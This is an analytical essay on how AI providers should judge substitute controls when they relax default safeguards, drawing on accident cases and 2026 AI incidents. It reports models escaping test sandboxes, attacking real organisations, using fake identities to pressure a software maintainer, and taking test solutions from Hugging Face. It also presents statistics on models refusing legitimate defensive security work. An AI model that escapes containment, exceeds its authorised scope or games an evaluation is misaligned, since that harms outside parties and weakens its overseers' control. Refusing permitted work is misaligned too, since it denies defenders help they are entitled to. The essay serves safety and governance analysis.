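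| The control addressed a different threat | a patrol in place of a fire barrier | confirming that every patrol took place | working out how far a fire could spread before the next patrol |
| The control shared a weakness with what it backed up | the Therac-25's software checks | testing the hardware | introducing a software error in a test without patients, to see whether anything else stops the beam |
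| The control decayed after approval | Uber's operators | testing new operators on a closed track | reviewing videos of experienced operators without warning |

The Waterford and Uber failures may need different remedies, although they can look alike because the workers and the operator all neglected to look for danger. Comparing logs with door records makes it harder to lie about a patrol, but it wouldn't help an honest operator who becomes less attentive after uneventful hours. To address that problem, Uber shortened shifts and added a second person and an immediate alert.

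A threat mismatch is the easiest problem to find before approval because the reviewer doesn't have to observe anyone. They can write down what the original safeguard prevents and trace what would happen with the substitute, as companies are asked to do in the payment-card worksheet. Decay is the hardest because evidence that was sound on the day of approval can become misleading, so the reviewer has to check again later.

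### The substitutes nobody investigated

These cases can't show how often substitutes fail, because they were investigated only after an accident. Suppose companies use 1,000 substitutes, of which 900 work and 100 are hollow. If one in 20 hollow substitutes leads to an investigated accident, and no working ones do, investigators will write five reports, all about hollow substitutes. Someone who read only those reports might conclude that substitutes never work, even though 90% of them do in this example.

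The same example also shows how accident reports can understate the problem. The other 95 hollow substitutes would produce no reports, because no accident tested them. No fire tested Waterford's skipped patrols either. They came to light through a phone call, an audit and investigations of the staff.

A good safety record can therefore be misleading. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but those trips were very little evidence of whether the operators were watching the road. US nuclear plants reported 125 fires from 1995 to 2007, all of which the NRC classified as having limited safety significance. But many of them were in areas that didn't affect a reactor's shutdown or occurred when the reactor was already off, so they didn't test whether a patrol could make up for a missing barrier.

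At Waterford, the inspectors found deficiencies in 9 of 20 impairments. That is closer to a failure rate, because they didn't wait for a fire before looking. But the figure comes from one plant that had already reported problems with its patrols, and the inspectors didn't describe the 20 as a random sample. To estimate how many of its approved substitutes are hollow, a provider would have to test a random sample drawn from all deployers, including those that have never reported an incident.

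## When have substitute controls failed around AI models?

No AI provider seems to have published a random check of the substitute controls it has approved, so the evidence about AI models also comes from failures that somebody noticed. The most detailed accounts are of cybersecurity tests in which models attacked real organisations unconnected to the tests. A tester can't measure how well a model can attack while classifiers block its attacks, so the provider relaxes that safeguard. The tester then relies on a substitute, usually an isolated environment called a sandbox, to keep the model away from real targets.

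A deployer proposes much the same bargain when it offers its own controls. Two other well-known cases look similar but don't seem to have involved a relaxation:

| Case | Who relaxed a default safeguard | What was supposed to limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by Irregular, an outside testing company, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, for the tester | an environment with no internet connection |
| A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), July 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, for the tester | limits in the instructions, and general security monitoring |
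| OpenAI's own test, July 2026 | OpenAI, for itself | a sandbox that OpenAI had tested |
| Storm-2139, a group that used stolen Azure accounts | nobody, as far as is known | customers' protection of their credentials |
| FoloToy's teddy bear, 2025 | nobody, as far as is known | the toymaker's own protections for children |

### A sealed environment with an open connection

Irregular builds simulated company networks that the model must break into to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company's models kept their safety training in these tests but ran without the usual classifiers and misuse monitoring. Anthropic calls this safe only if the tester contains the test properly.

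The tests relied on having no internet connection for containment, but a misconfiguration had left one open, and neither company knew. In six test runs, Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations. In four of those runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

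Someone could have found the fault by trying to open an outside website from the test machine. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. The earliest known incident was in January 2026, about six months before anyone discovered the problem.

A sentence in the prompt telling Claude that it had no internet access took the place of a check. The sentence made the failure worse, because Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now recommends telling a model not to use the internet, rather than that it can't. That instruction still makes sense if the connection turns out to be open.

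Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four runs after recognising that the target was real, so the false sentence doesn't fully explain its behaviour. In a preliminary review, Anthropic attributed the behaviour to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. At least in the older models, training was therefore a poor backup for the missing classifiers.

Anthropic says that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what happened, but it gave no test results to support this. If Anthropic is right, the case resembles that of the two Therac machines, where the same fault did far less damage on the one that still had the original safeguard.

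### Two providers and one tester

The same fault affected a second provider. In its account of outside testing, OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular told it on 29 July that OpenAI models had reached the internet from a misconfigured environment. One model had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

This was a common-cause failure across companies, because both providers' approvals of the tester depended on an environment that neither knew was open. One provider's approval was therefore not a good reason for the other to feel reassured.

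In a company-wide effort that began in April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by third parties. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. This was an easy mistake to make because the test network was made up of fictional companies and seemed to contain nothing worth protecting.

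Anthropic's first search for incidents also missed at least one. It covered about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found another set of transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and these contained a fourth incident, the one from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as severe. So the planned outside review helped before METR reached any conclusions, because preparing for it exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search.

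Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. When it resumed them, it asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices:

- run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape the sandbox first, under close human supervision;
- confirm that the task can be solved, since models look for other routes when it can't;
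- state which targets and actions are in scope;
- monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes out of scope.

These practices address the missing classifiers' job much more directly than the published conditions for trusted access do. Their weakness is that the tester appears to do the verifying. Anthropic has promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors, but the published practices don't require Anthropic to see the result of a connection test before removing the safeguards.

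They also leave out an important group of customers, the partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. In August, Anthropic was still developing companion practices for them. Many of these partners can't offer isolation as a substitute. A firm that tests a client's live website, for example, has to connect the model to that site, so the firm would have to restrict which addresses the model can reach instead.

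### When the tester leaves the internet on

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which the institute deliberately gave AI agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. As a trusted testing partner, AISI could also switch off the providers' cyber classifiers. It ran the test 122 times with seven models.

In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in about one in five of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

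AISI's sandbox separated the agents from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But the classifiers had also protected people outside AISI, which the sandbox did not do. Outsiders still had the protection of the model's training, the instructions and AISI's security monitoring. The instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, according to OpenAI, but they didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet.

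AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers only on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped everything within about an hour.

AISI had accepted this arrangement for earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Uber weakened its substitute after approval by taking a person out of the car. AISI's controls became inadequate without being weakened, because the models became more capable.

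The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had no network restrictions in this evaluation. Since the classifiers were also off, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". His judgement is easier to make in hindsight, but AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so a better substitute was available.

Vetting could hardly have helped, because AISI is a government institute and nobody there wanted the agents to attack a stranger. Hardware keys and background checks address thieves and dishonest employees, but here the harmful attempts came from the model during an authorised task. A provider estimating an agent's residual risk therefore has to count harmful actions that no user asked for.

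It is unclear whether better training makes such actions rarer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. If they were more aware of being evaluated, good test results could overstate how safely they would behave in a deployer's product.

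### OpenAI's tested sandbox

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a test. The models had "reduced cyber refusals", and OpenAI (2026) ran the test without the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity in its products. It relied instead on what it called a highly isolated environment. The case is good evidence about isolation as a substitute control, but it is of little help in deciding how a provider should judge an outside applicant, because OpenAI granted the relaxation to itself.

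The environment had one permitted opening, an internal service for downloading software. The models found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet. They then searched for solutions to the test and took some from Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. A simple connection test would have exposed the problem at Irregular but might have found nothing wrong here. Validation shows that a sandbox blocks the routes testers thought to try, but these models used a huge amount of computing power looking for others. They also had a reason to keep looking, because the evaluation included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and nearly all the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these.

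OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI had improved a monitor using what it learned from the incident. Still, it suggests that the company could have added a second layer of protection with tools much like those it already used elsewhere.

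A follow-up experiment found that another protection had been missing. When OpenAI ran the models with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before the user's request), their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Neither the software nor the prompt is a safety filter, but a deployer that builds its own agent through the API also runs without them, so it can lose this kind of protection without asking to relax any safety settings.

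### Warnings before the attack

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw a model gain internet access it wasn't allowed to have. In early July, the agents overloaded the software-download service and caused an outage. OpenAI's security team opened an incident, blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The evaluations then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had internet access again. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage didn't know how significant the earlier signs were. AECL had made a similar mistake with its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, when it modified a suspect switch and hospitals went on treating patients.

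Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the investigation connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. On either account, Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

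The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, the Hugging Face attack was an unusually serious example of a frequent failure. Meta has also disclosed an incident of this kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### Isolation with monitoring behind it

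According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the July incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI set out its revised approach on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, under the heading of defence in depth. It now monitors all internal uses that involve tools and has teams of its own models try to escape its sandboxes.

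On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. Isolation had failed again after two months of hardening, but this time OpenAI's monitors detected the breach. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

A kill switch also failed during the response, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). EconoTimes describes a system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If Control Room becomes unavailable, output from the most capable research models also stops. A deployer's monitoring could work the same way, so that relaxed access shuts off if the monitor breaks.

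### What the default safeguards cost Hugging Face

The July attack, carried out by models whose safeguards OpenAI had reduced, is also one of the best arguments for granting relaxations. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face's response team first tried to defend itself with a model from an unnamed US lab, but that the model's default cyber safeguards hindered the work. The team then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

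OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. That will help with the next attack, but approval during an emergency may come too late. According to California's complaint, this attack lasted about two and a half days. Even Anthropic's current two-day approval target for its easiest tier would have used up most of that time. An organisation that may need relaxed access in a crisis should get it in advance, and could leave it switched off until it is needed.

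### Has anyone misused trusted access?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of an approved customer deliberately misusing a trusted access programme. This is only mildly reassuring, because the programmes are new, customers and providers have little reason to publicise misuse, and a careful insider might never trigger an alert.

The closest public case involved a supplier. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small number of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* relays a Bloomberg report that a small group of outsiders gained access on the day of the announcement. Anthropic confirmed it was investigating. Tom's Hardware reports that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used their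 privileged access to reach the model.

If these reports are accurate, the intruders got in another way, so checks on the approved customers did not stop them. This resembles the earlier case of Anthropic's contractor platform, where outside vendors did the vetting and the classifiers were off. A provider that vets every applicant for a restricted model also has to vet the suppliers that have access to it.

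### Why thieves want these accounts

Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 shows there is a market for AI access without effective safeguards. Microsoft sued members of the group in a US federal court in December 2024, and in February 2025 it named four of them, who were in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft says the group used customers' credentials exposed in public sources to get into accounts with AI services, including Azure OpenAI. It says the group then altered what the services could do and resold the access, with instructions for making harmful material such as nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

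Microsoft didn't say it had relaxed the filters on the stolen accounts, so this case isn't evidence that a granted relaxation failed. It does show that thieves will work to get a less restricted model, because Storm-2139 had to bypass the safeguards itself before it had anything to sell. An account whose filters the provider has already switched off would save thieves that work and should be worth more to them, which is a good reason for the strict credential rules in trusted access programmes.

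METR, an organisation that specialises in AI risk, disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit (METR, 2026). The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The theft could have been much more serious if the key had also given access to a model with its safeguards removed. A deployer can limit this risk by keeping relaxed access on a separate key that its everyday software never uses.

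### The teddy bear that needed more than the defaults

FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker, sold a talking bear called Kumma that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025, researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear had told them where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics in detail. The toy's protections became less reliable in longer conversations.

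OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. The company withdrew its products and announced a safety review, then resumed sales about a week later.

There is no public sign that FoloToy asked OpenAI to relax any safety settings. The case shows weak controls at a deployer whose product needed more protection than the defaults gave it. A general-purpose model can reasonably tell an adult where people usually keep matches, but a toy shouldn't tell a five-year-old. FoloToy therefore had to add a control for a harm that OpenAI's defaults may not have been designed to prevent. If a provider had compared FoloToy's filter only with its own defaults, it could have found them equally good and approved an unsafe toy.

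The suspension stopped OpenAI's models from giving children further answers, but only after outsiders had bought the toy and talked to it. A short test with a pretend child might have missed the problem, because the worst answers came later in the conversation. A provider reviewing such a product would need to test it for as long as a child might play with it.

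## Which criteria should decide a request, from application to withdrawal?

A provider has to decide what harm a substitute control must prevent before it assesses how well the control works. For example, a filter as good as OpenAI's defaults could still have left FoloToy's teddy bear unsafe for a five-year-old.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a similar order for developers assessing their own safeguards. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes them, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, and plans regular reassessment. It then decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. A deployer's request also requires the provider to ask, before these steps, whether it should let anyone replace this safeguard and why the deployer can't work with it.

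Two hypothetical requests illustrate how such a review could work. In both, the provider has filters like Azure's, which grade violent and hateful content by severity and check prompts and outputs separately.

- A moderation firm sorts posts that users of a social network have reported. It wants the violence and hate filters off, since only its trained staff see the text.
- A companion app lets the public chat with invented characters. It wants the same filters off because users complain about interrupted stories, and it offers a list of banned words instead.

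### Safeguards that nobody should trade

If one successful request could help someone kill thousands of people, nobody can show that vetting makes up for a missing filter, and a test large enough to show that a replacement filter is as good as the default would be impractical. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biology questions models should refuse, recommends keeping restrictions on the most dangerous regulated pathogens and toxins even for verified researchers.

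Most violent and hateful text doesn't belong in this group. But Microsoft's highest grade for violence includes terrorist propaganda and the planning of attacks, and the companion app's request would unblock both for the general public. The provider should exclude high-severity violence from the request before assessing the rest.

The moderation firm is different because it has to read terrorist propaganda to remove it, but doesn't need the model to write any. The provider can therefore consider relaxing the firm's prompt filters at every severity, while being much stricter about relaxing its output filters.

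### Does the deployer need the change?

The moderation firm can use a sample of blocked posts to show that even the loosest threshold blocks the most urgent ones. But its model returns only a category, such as "credible threat", and this limit on its output supports relaxing only the prompt filters.

The provider should also check that relaxing the settings would solve the deployer's problem. Even with the filters off, the model may refuse some posts because of its training, and the firm might then need a different model. *Managed customers* (Hussein, 2025) is a post by a start-up that asked Microsoft to remove its filters because answers took about 50 seconds to begin. A reviewer would want to know how much of that delay the filters caused before considering a substitute.

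The companion app has a weaker case. Under payment-card rules, customers' preferences don't count as a constraint. The app also hasn't tried the high threshold, which any Azure customer can choose and which allows graphic scenes. The provider could still consider the request under the rules' customized approach, which requires no constraint, but the list of banned words would then have to be at least as good as the filter.

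### Matching each threat with a control

| Threat | Moderation firm's protection | Companion app's protection |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for propaganda or for instructions to hurt someone | staff can submit only reported posts, and the firm's software shows them only a category | the word list |
| Violent or hateful text upsets or influences a reader | none needed, since staff already read these posts | the word list, although some readers may be children or in crisis |
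| A character gradually encourages a user's violent plan | none needed, since there is no conversation | the word list |
| A thief uses a stolen API key | the key works only from the firm's network | none, because the thief can bypass the app |

Where the table entry is "none needed", the relaxation adds no risk of that kind, so the firm is *scoping* in NIST's sense. The provider still has to confirm the facts, for example that the firm doesn't pass the text on to anyone else.

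The firm's main weakness is that its API key could be stolen. Its software limits what staff can ask and see, but a thief can call the provider's API without using that software. The provider's filters would still apply to the thief, which is a good reason to leave the output filters on. Suppose a thief sends 2,000 hostile requests, of which 100 would get through with both filters on, 200 with only the output filter on, and all 2,000 with no filters. If the provider removes only the prompt filter, the network restriction has to stop at least half of such attacks to keep the number that get through at 100 or fewer. If the provider removes both filters, the restriction has to stop at least 95%.

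The word list works badly even with ordinary users. It may miss "How do I make sure he never wakes up?" and flag "this exam is killing me" because of the word "killing". Misspellings and other languages would also get past it. Compared with the default settings, the list could miss more harmful requests and interrupt more harmless stories, and those interruptions were the app's original complaint.

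### How much evidence, and from whom?

It can take thousands of test cases to show that two good filters are nearly equal, but far fewer to show that one is much worse. Suppose the default filter misses 5 of 100 harmful messages and the word list misses 60. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 44 to 66 percentage points, so the provider can stop testing. It could give every applicant a short screening test like this and reserve the long one for substitutes that pass.

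The moderation firm needs a different kind of test, because most of its protection comes from how its system is built. The provider's engineers could:

- log in as a member of staff and try to send the model a prompt of their own;
- submit a post that asks for an attack plan, and check that only a category comes back;
- use the key from outside the firm's network;
- use the key from inside the network without the firm's software, and check that the output filters still block harmful answers.

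The last test checks what protection remains after one control fails. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an industry report, explains that testing controls separately makes it easier to find the weak one, while testing them together can reveal problems in how they interact, even when each works properly.

The AI Security Institute recommends that third parties gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for claims by AI developers, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that could withstand deception. A provider could scale its checks on deployers in the same way. Its own engineers can test the moderation firm's network restriction, since the result is hard to misread. If the companion app offered a trained classifier for public use, the provider should bring in independent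 red-teamers whom the app didn't choose. The provider's sales staff shouldn't choose them either, because the provider earns money from approvals.

### The two decisions

| | Moderation firm | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | approve in part | refuse, with reasons |
| Filters | violence and hate filters off for prompts; output filters and jailbreak detection stay on | no change |
| Conditions | submissions only from the queue of reported posts; key restricted to the firm's network; monitoring stays on; firm reports a suspected key theft within 24 hours | a new application needs a better substitute and a way to keep children out |
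| Scope | one project, one model version, sorting reported posts | a new application could cover only fiction for adults |
| Expiry | 12 months, or a change of model if that comes first | none, since nothing was approved |

When the provider refuses the request, it should tell the app's developer what could be approved instead. Azure grades both graphic depictions of violence and instructions for hurting a person as medium severity, so a looser threshold lets both through. The developer could build a classifier that allows graphic fiction but blocks usable instructions and encouragement of real violence. The provider would test the classifier on long conversations as well as single messages, and would keep blocking high-severity text itself.

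Both applicants asked to have the violence and hate filters turned off, and both may be equally honest. The outcomes differ because the firm's design blocks most of the ways harm could occur, and the app's word list does not.

### Where AI differs from payment cards

Most of these questions come from Appendix B of PCI DSS, but AI providers will find them harder to answer.

Encrypting a card number has one purpose, whereas a violence filter may block a stalker, a terrorist and a novelist. A substitute safeguard may stop one of them but not another. An account with relaxed filters can also be used for work that nobody approved. If no other safeguard remained, someone could use the moderation firm's key to write threats as easily as to sort them, so the approval has to restrict the key and the software as well as the stated use.

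Attackers also make the evidence go out of date. A filter that caught last year's jailbreaks may miss this month's. This is less of a problem in card security, where thieves adapt too, but a hardware token that stopped a stolen password last year will usually stop one today. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) bases its argument partly on the developer noticing and reducing a growing risk before it passes a threshold, and uses one month as a placeholder for how long this takes. A provider should ask deployers how long they would take to do the same. If a new jailbreak spreads in a week and the deployer updates its filter once a quarter, the filter could be vulnerable for nearly three months.

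Cardholders have no say in a shop's security decisions, just as people harmed by an app's user have no say in the app's safety settings. But the shop's acquiring bank can overrule the assessor, and it has its own reasons to worry about fraud. Nobody in an AI review has a similar stake in protecting the victim. The provider's misuse team probably comes closest, so it should be able to overrule an account manager who wants to approve a request.

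Deployers also have a less definite target than merchants do, because the conditions that Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI publish don't give a miss rate that a replacement must match. Providers have reason to keep some details secret, since an attacker could practise on a published test set. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, discusses a similar problem in the government's review of new AI models. She points out that the government has long published the export-control thresholds that companies must observe while keeping its methods of assessment classified. A provider could likewise publish the harm it wants to prevent, the attackers it has in mind and the margin it will accept, while keeping the test cases secret.

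A new model can invalidate some of the old evidence. A more capable model may give better help to each attacker who gets through, so a miss rate that was acceptable before may no longer be. The provider needs to recheck any result that depends on what the model writes, but it doesn't have to repeat every test. For example, a key that fails outside the firm's network will fail there whichever model it calls.

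### When to retest, suspend or withdraw

| What happens | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| The deployer wants to use a new model | repeats the tests that depend on the model before relaxing its safeguards |
| The deployer changes its product, its users or the substitute | reviews the change in advance and retests the controls it affects |
| A new jailbreak starts to spread | tries it on the substitute within days |
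| The reason for the request disappears | ends the relaxation after a notice period |
| Monitoring produces a severe alert, someone steals a key, or a control fails a test | restores the default and investigates |
| The deployer lied in its application or keeps ignoring alerts | withdraws approval |

Suspension should require much less evidence than withdrawal because the provider can reverse it quickly. Let *q* be the chance that an alert is real, *H* the harm a real attack would do each day, and *C* the daily cost of restoring the default. Suspending makes sense when *qH* > *C*. Suppose one alert in 50 is real, a real attack would do $100,000 of damage a day, and restoring the default would cost $1,000 a day. The expected damage is $2,000 a day, so the provider should suspend even though the deployer is probably innocent.

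*C* includes harm to other people. If the provider restores the moderation firm's prompt filters, the model can no longer sort the most serious threats, and the people threatened may wait longer for help. The firm should therefore agree in advance to send blocked posts straight to its staff. Restoring the filters is much less disruptive than closing the account, which would stop the firm's ordinary work as well.

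Current programmes leave these decisions largely to the provider. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw cyber access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, which helps if it has better evidence, but Anthropic describes no appeal to a different reviewer. Nell, an Azure customer whose account was blocked in September 2025, asked on a public forum why it had been blocked and whether the block would lift by itself. Microsoft's staff restored the account.

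De Mooy's proposals for government reviews would improve this process. She wants a maximum review period, a fixed set of possible outcomes, written reasons, a clear way to get a restriction lifted, and an appeal to a separate authority. A provider could adopt nearly all of this, with appeals heard by someone who works outside sales and took no part in the original decision. The provider might have to withhold details that would reveal to attackers how its monitoring works, but it can still tell the deployer which condition the deployer broke.

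Her proposal that a model's release should go ahead if the government's time runs out fits relaxation requests less well. Automatically approving a relaxation because the provider missed its deadline would put strangers at risk because of a delay they didn't cause. An overdue decision should go to a more senior reviewer instead. A deadline that favours the deployer makes more sense after a suspension. If the provider has found nothing wrong within, say, ten working days, it should restore the relaxation or issue a withdrawal that the deployer can appeal.

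### What refusal costs

Microsoft turned down Bell's start-up as "Unmanaged" after it had spent a year building a product that has to process sensitive material. According to Bell, Microsoft also said it couldn't accept applications for managed status at the time, so the start-up had no obvious way to qualify. Rahimi (2023), in *Data Science*, reported that Microsoft refused a financial technology company for the same reason. The company's staff then asked Microsoft's sales experts how to become a managed customer, without success. Hussein received the same one-word explanation, although his start-up belonged to a Microsoft programme and had a customer manager.

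These forum posts show that such complaints have persisted since 2023, but they don't show how common the complaints are, because approved applicants have little reason to post. Microsoft may also have had reasons it didn't share. Still, none of the three applicants describes being asked how its own controls worked.

Refusing or delaying a request can block a deployer with a strong case. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, described software that transcribes notes for psychologists and psychiatrists. The self-harm filter blocked routine phrases, including records that a patient had denied suicidal thoughts. A Microsoft forum moderator replied that the company generally expects safeguards such as verified clinicians, audit logs, patient consent and a design that lets only authorised clinicians see unmoderated text. The last is the most relevant because it would keep suicidal members of the public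 away from the unfiltered model. Under the review described above, this request would have a real constraint, and the readers would be the clinicians who dictated the notes.

Researchers complain about OpenAI's biology safeguards in the forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. A virologist in Taiwan couldn't get an answer about acidity inside infected cells, and couldn't apply for trusted access because the university had no institutional account. A researcher concerned about colleagues in Brazil argued that the restrictions add to existing inequalities in equipment and funding. In another thread, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, csernab had the impression that access was available only in the US, or at least hard for individuals to get. OpenAI could correct that impression by listing the eligible countries.

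A doctoral student in the US suggested a yearly check of individuals' backgrounds, qualifications and publications. That would help the virologist, but it would protect OpenAI less than dealing with an institution that supervises its staff and can be held to a contract. OpenAI could offer individuals a smaller relaxation, as Anthropic does for cybersecurity. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter recommends matching access to each tool's risk and applying transparent criteria consistently, so that responsible users aren't excluded.

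*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about wrongful refusals. It analyses 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defended computer networks against professional attackers. Three models refused 12.2% of these legitimate requests, and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack. When students said they were authorised, the refusal rate was 21.8%, compared with 11.6% when they didn't. Harder requests could explain part of that gap, but removing the statement from the same tasks reduced the rate to 13.7%. The models date from 2024, and the study counted vague answers as refusals, so the figures don't show how often current models refuse. But they illustrate why a deployer can't always prevent wrongful refusals by explaining itself in the prompt.

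Some defenders switch to another model. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to find security problems in the engineer's own product. Claude found one, but the safeguards then blocked further work. The engineer objected to the wait, the identity check and the loss of data-retention exemptions, and used GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, to confirm and fix the problem.

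An attacker could have used GLM 5.3 for the same task, so blocking Claude probably prevented little harm. But that is only one task, and the argument is weaker for harder ones. Ee and Kraprayoon wrote in *Beyond Glasswing* (June 2026) that open-weight models had tended to lag the best models by about eight months, so blocking the newest capabilities can still give defenders that long to prepare. The provider should check what open models can do when it decides whether a default's benefits still outweigh its drawbacks.

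### Four positions

Providers can learn who is making a request by vetting customers, but not from the request's text alone. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that if the provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users lose nothing and gain a way to get an answer. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

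Safety stays the same only if verification keeps out nearly all attackers. Wybitul assumes providers can arrange this, but *BioTIER* warns that users may share or fake credentials and that intent is harder to verify than identity. Wybitul concedes that linking names to questions creates a risk of surveillance, and that some legitimate researchers can't get the required certificates.

Testing the control avoids judging people by their employer or country, so a start-up with a good filter could pass even where a famous bank fails. It also protects against a dishonest employee whom vetting missed. But no filter can detect whether a penetration tester has the target's permission, and requiring every applicant to pay for a long red-teaming exercise would exclude many of the small companies that the "Unmanaged" rule excludes now.

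Others want providers never to relax settings that guard against the gravest harms, because a single mistake could be catastrophic and no indemnity or later suspension could undo it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) supports a broader approach, in which access narrows as a system's capability and potential for harm grow, though vetted organisations could still use the most powerful systems.

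The main objection is that much of the danger lies outside the providers' control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found high misuse potential in 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools, of which 61.5% were fully open source. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools. This weakens the case for blocking a model from doing what those tools already do, but many of them require expertise, and a general model that explains each step could help people who lack it.

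Organisations that are refused direct access to a model can still get some of its benefits. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes promoting, managing or denying access to cyber capabilities according to their risk. It suggests that the operator of a very dangerous model could use it to test other organisations' defences and share the results with them, without giving them control of the model.

Leaving the choice to deployers would stop a few AI companies from deciding who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power in the industry, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that closed models make defence depend on a vendor's private decisions. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, the security executive Jaya Baloo accepts that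 restrictions can slow less skilled attackers but argues that they hurt defenders more. She compares them to 1990s export controls on encryption, which she says mainly delayed defenders. Her test is whether the total benefit to defence outweighs the advantage to attackers.

That is a good test, but an individual deployer has little reason to apply it when other people bear most of the harm. Baloo's argument better supports loosening a default for everyone. If a safeguard blocks thousands of defenders and barely slows attackers, the provider should fix the safeguard instead of making each defender apply for an exemption. OpenAI partly agrees. It wrote in April 2026 that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but it still verifies users before giving them more permissive models.

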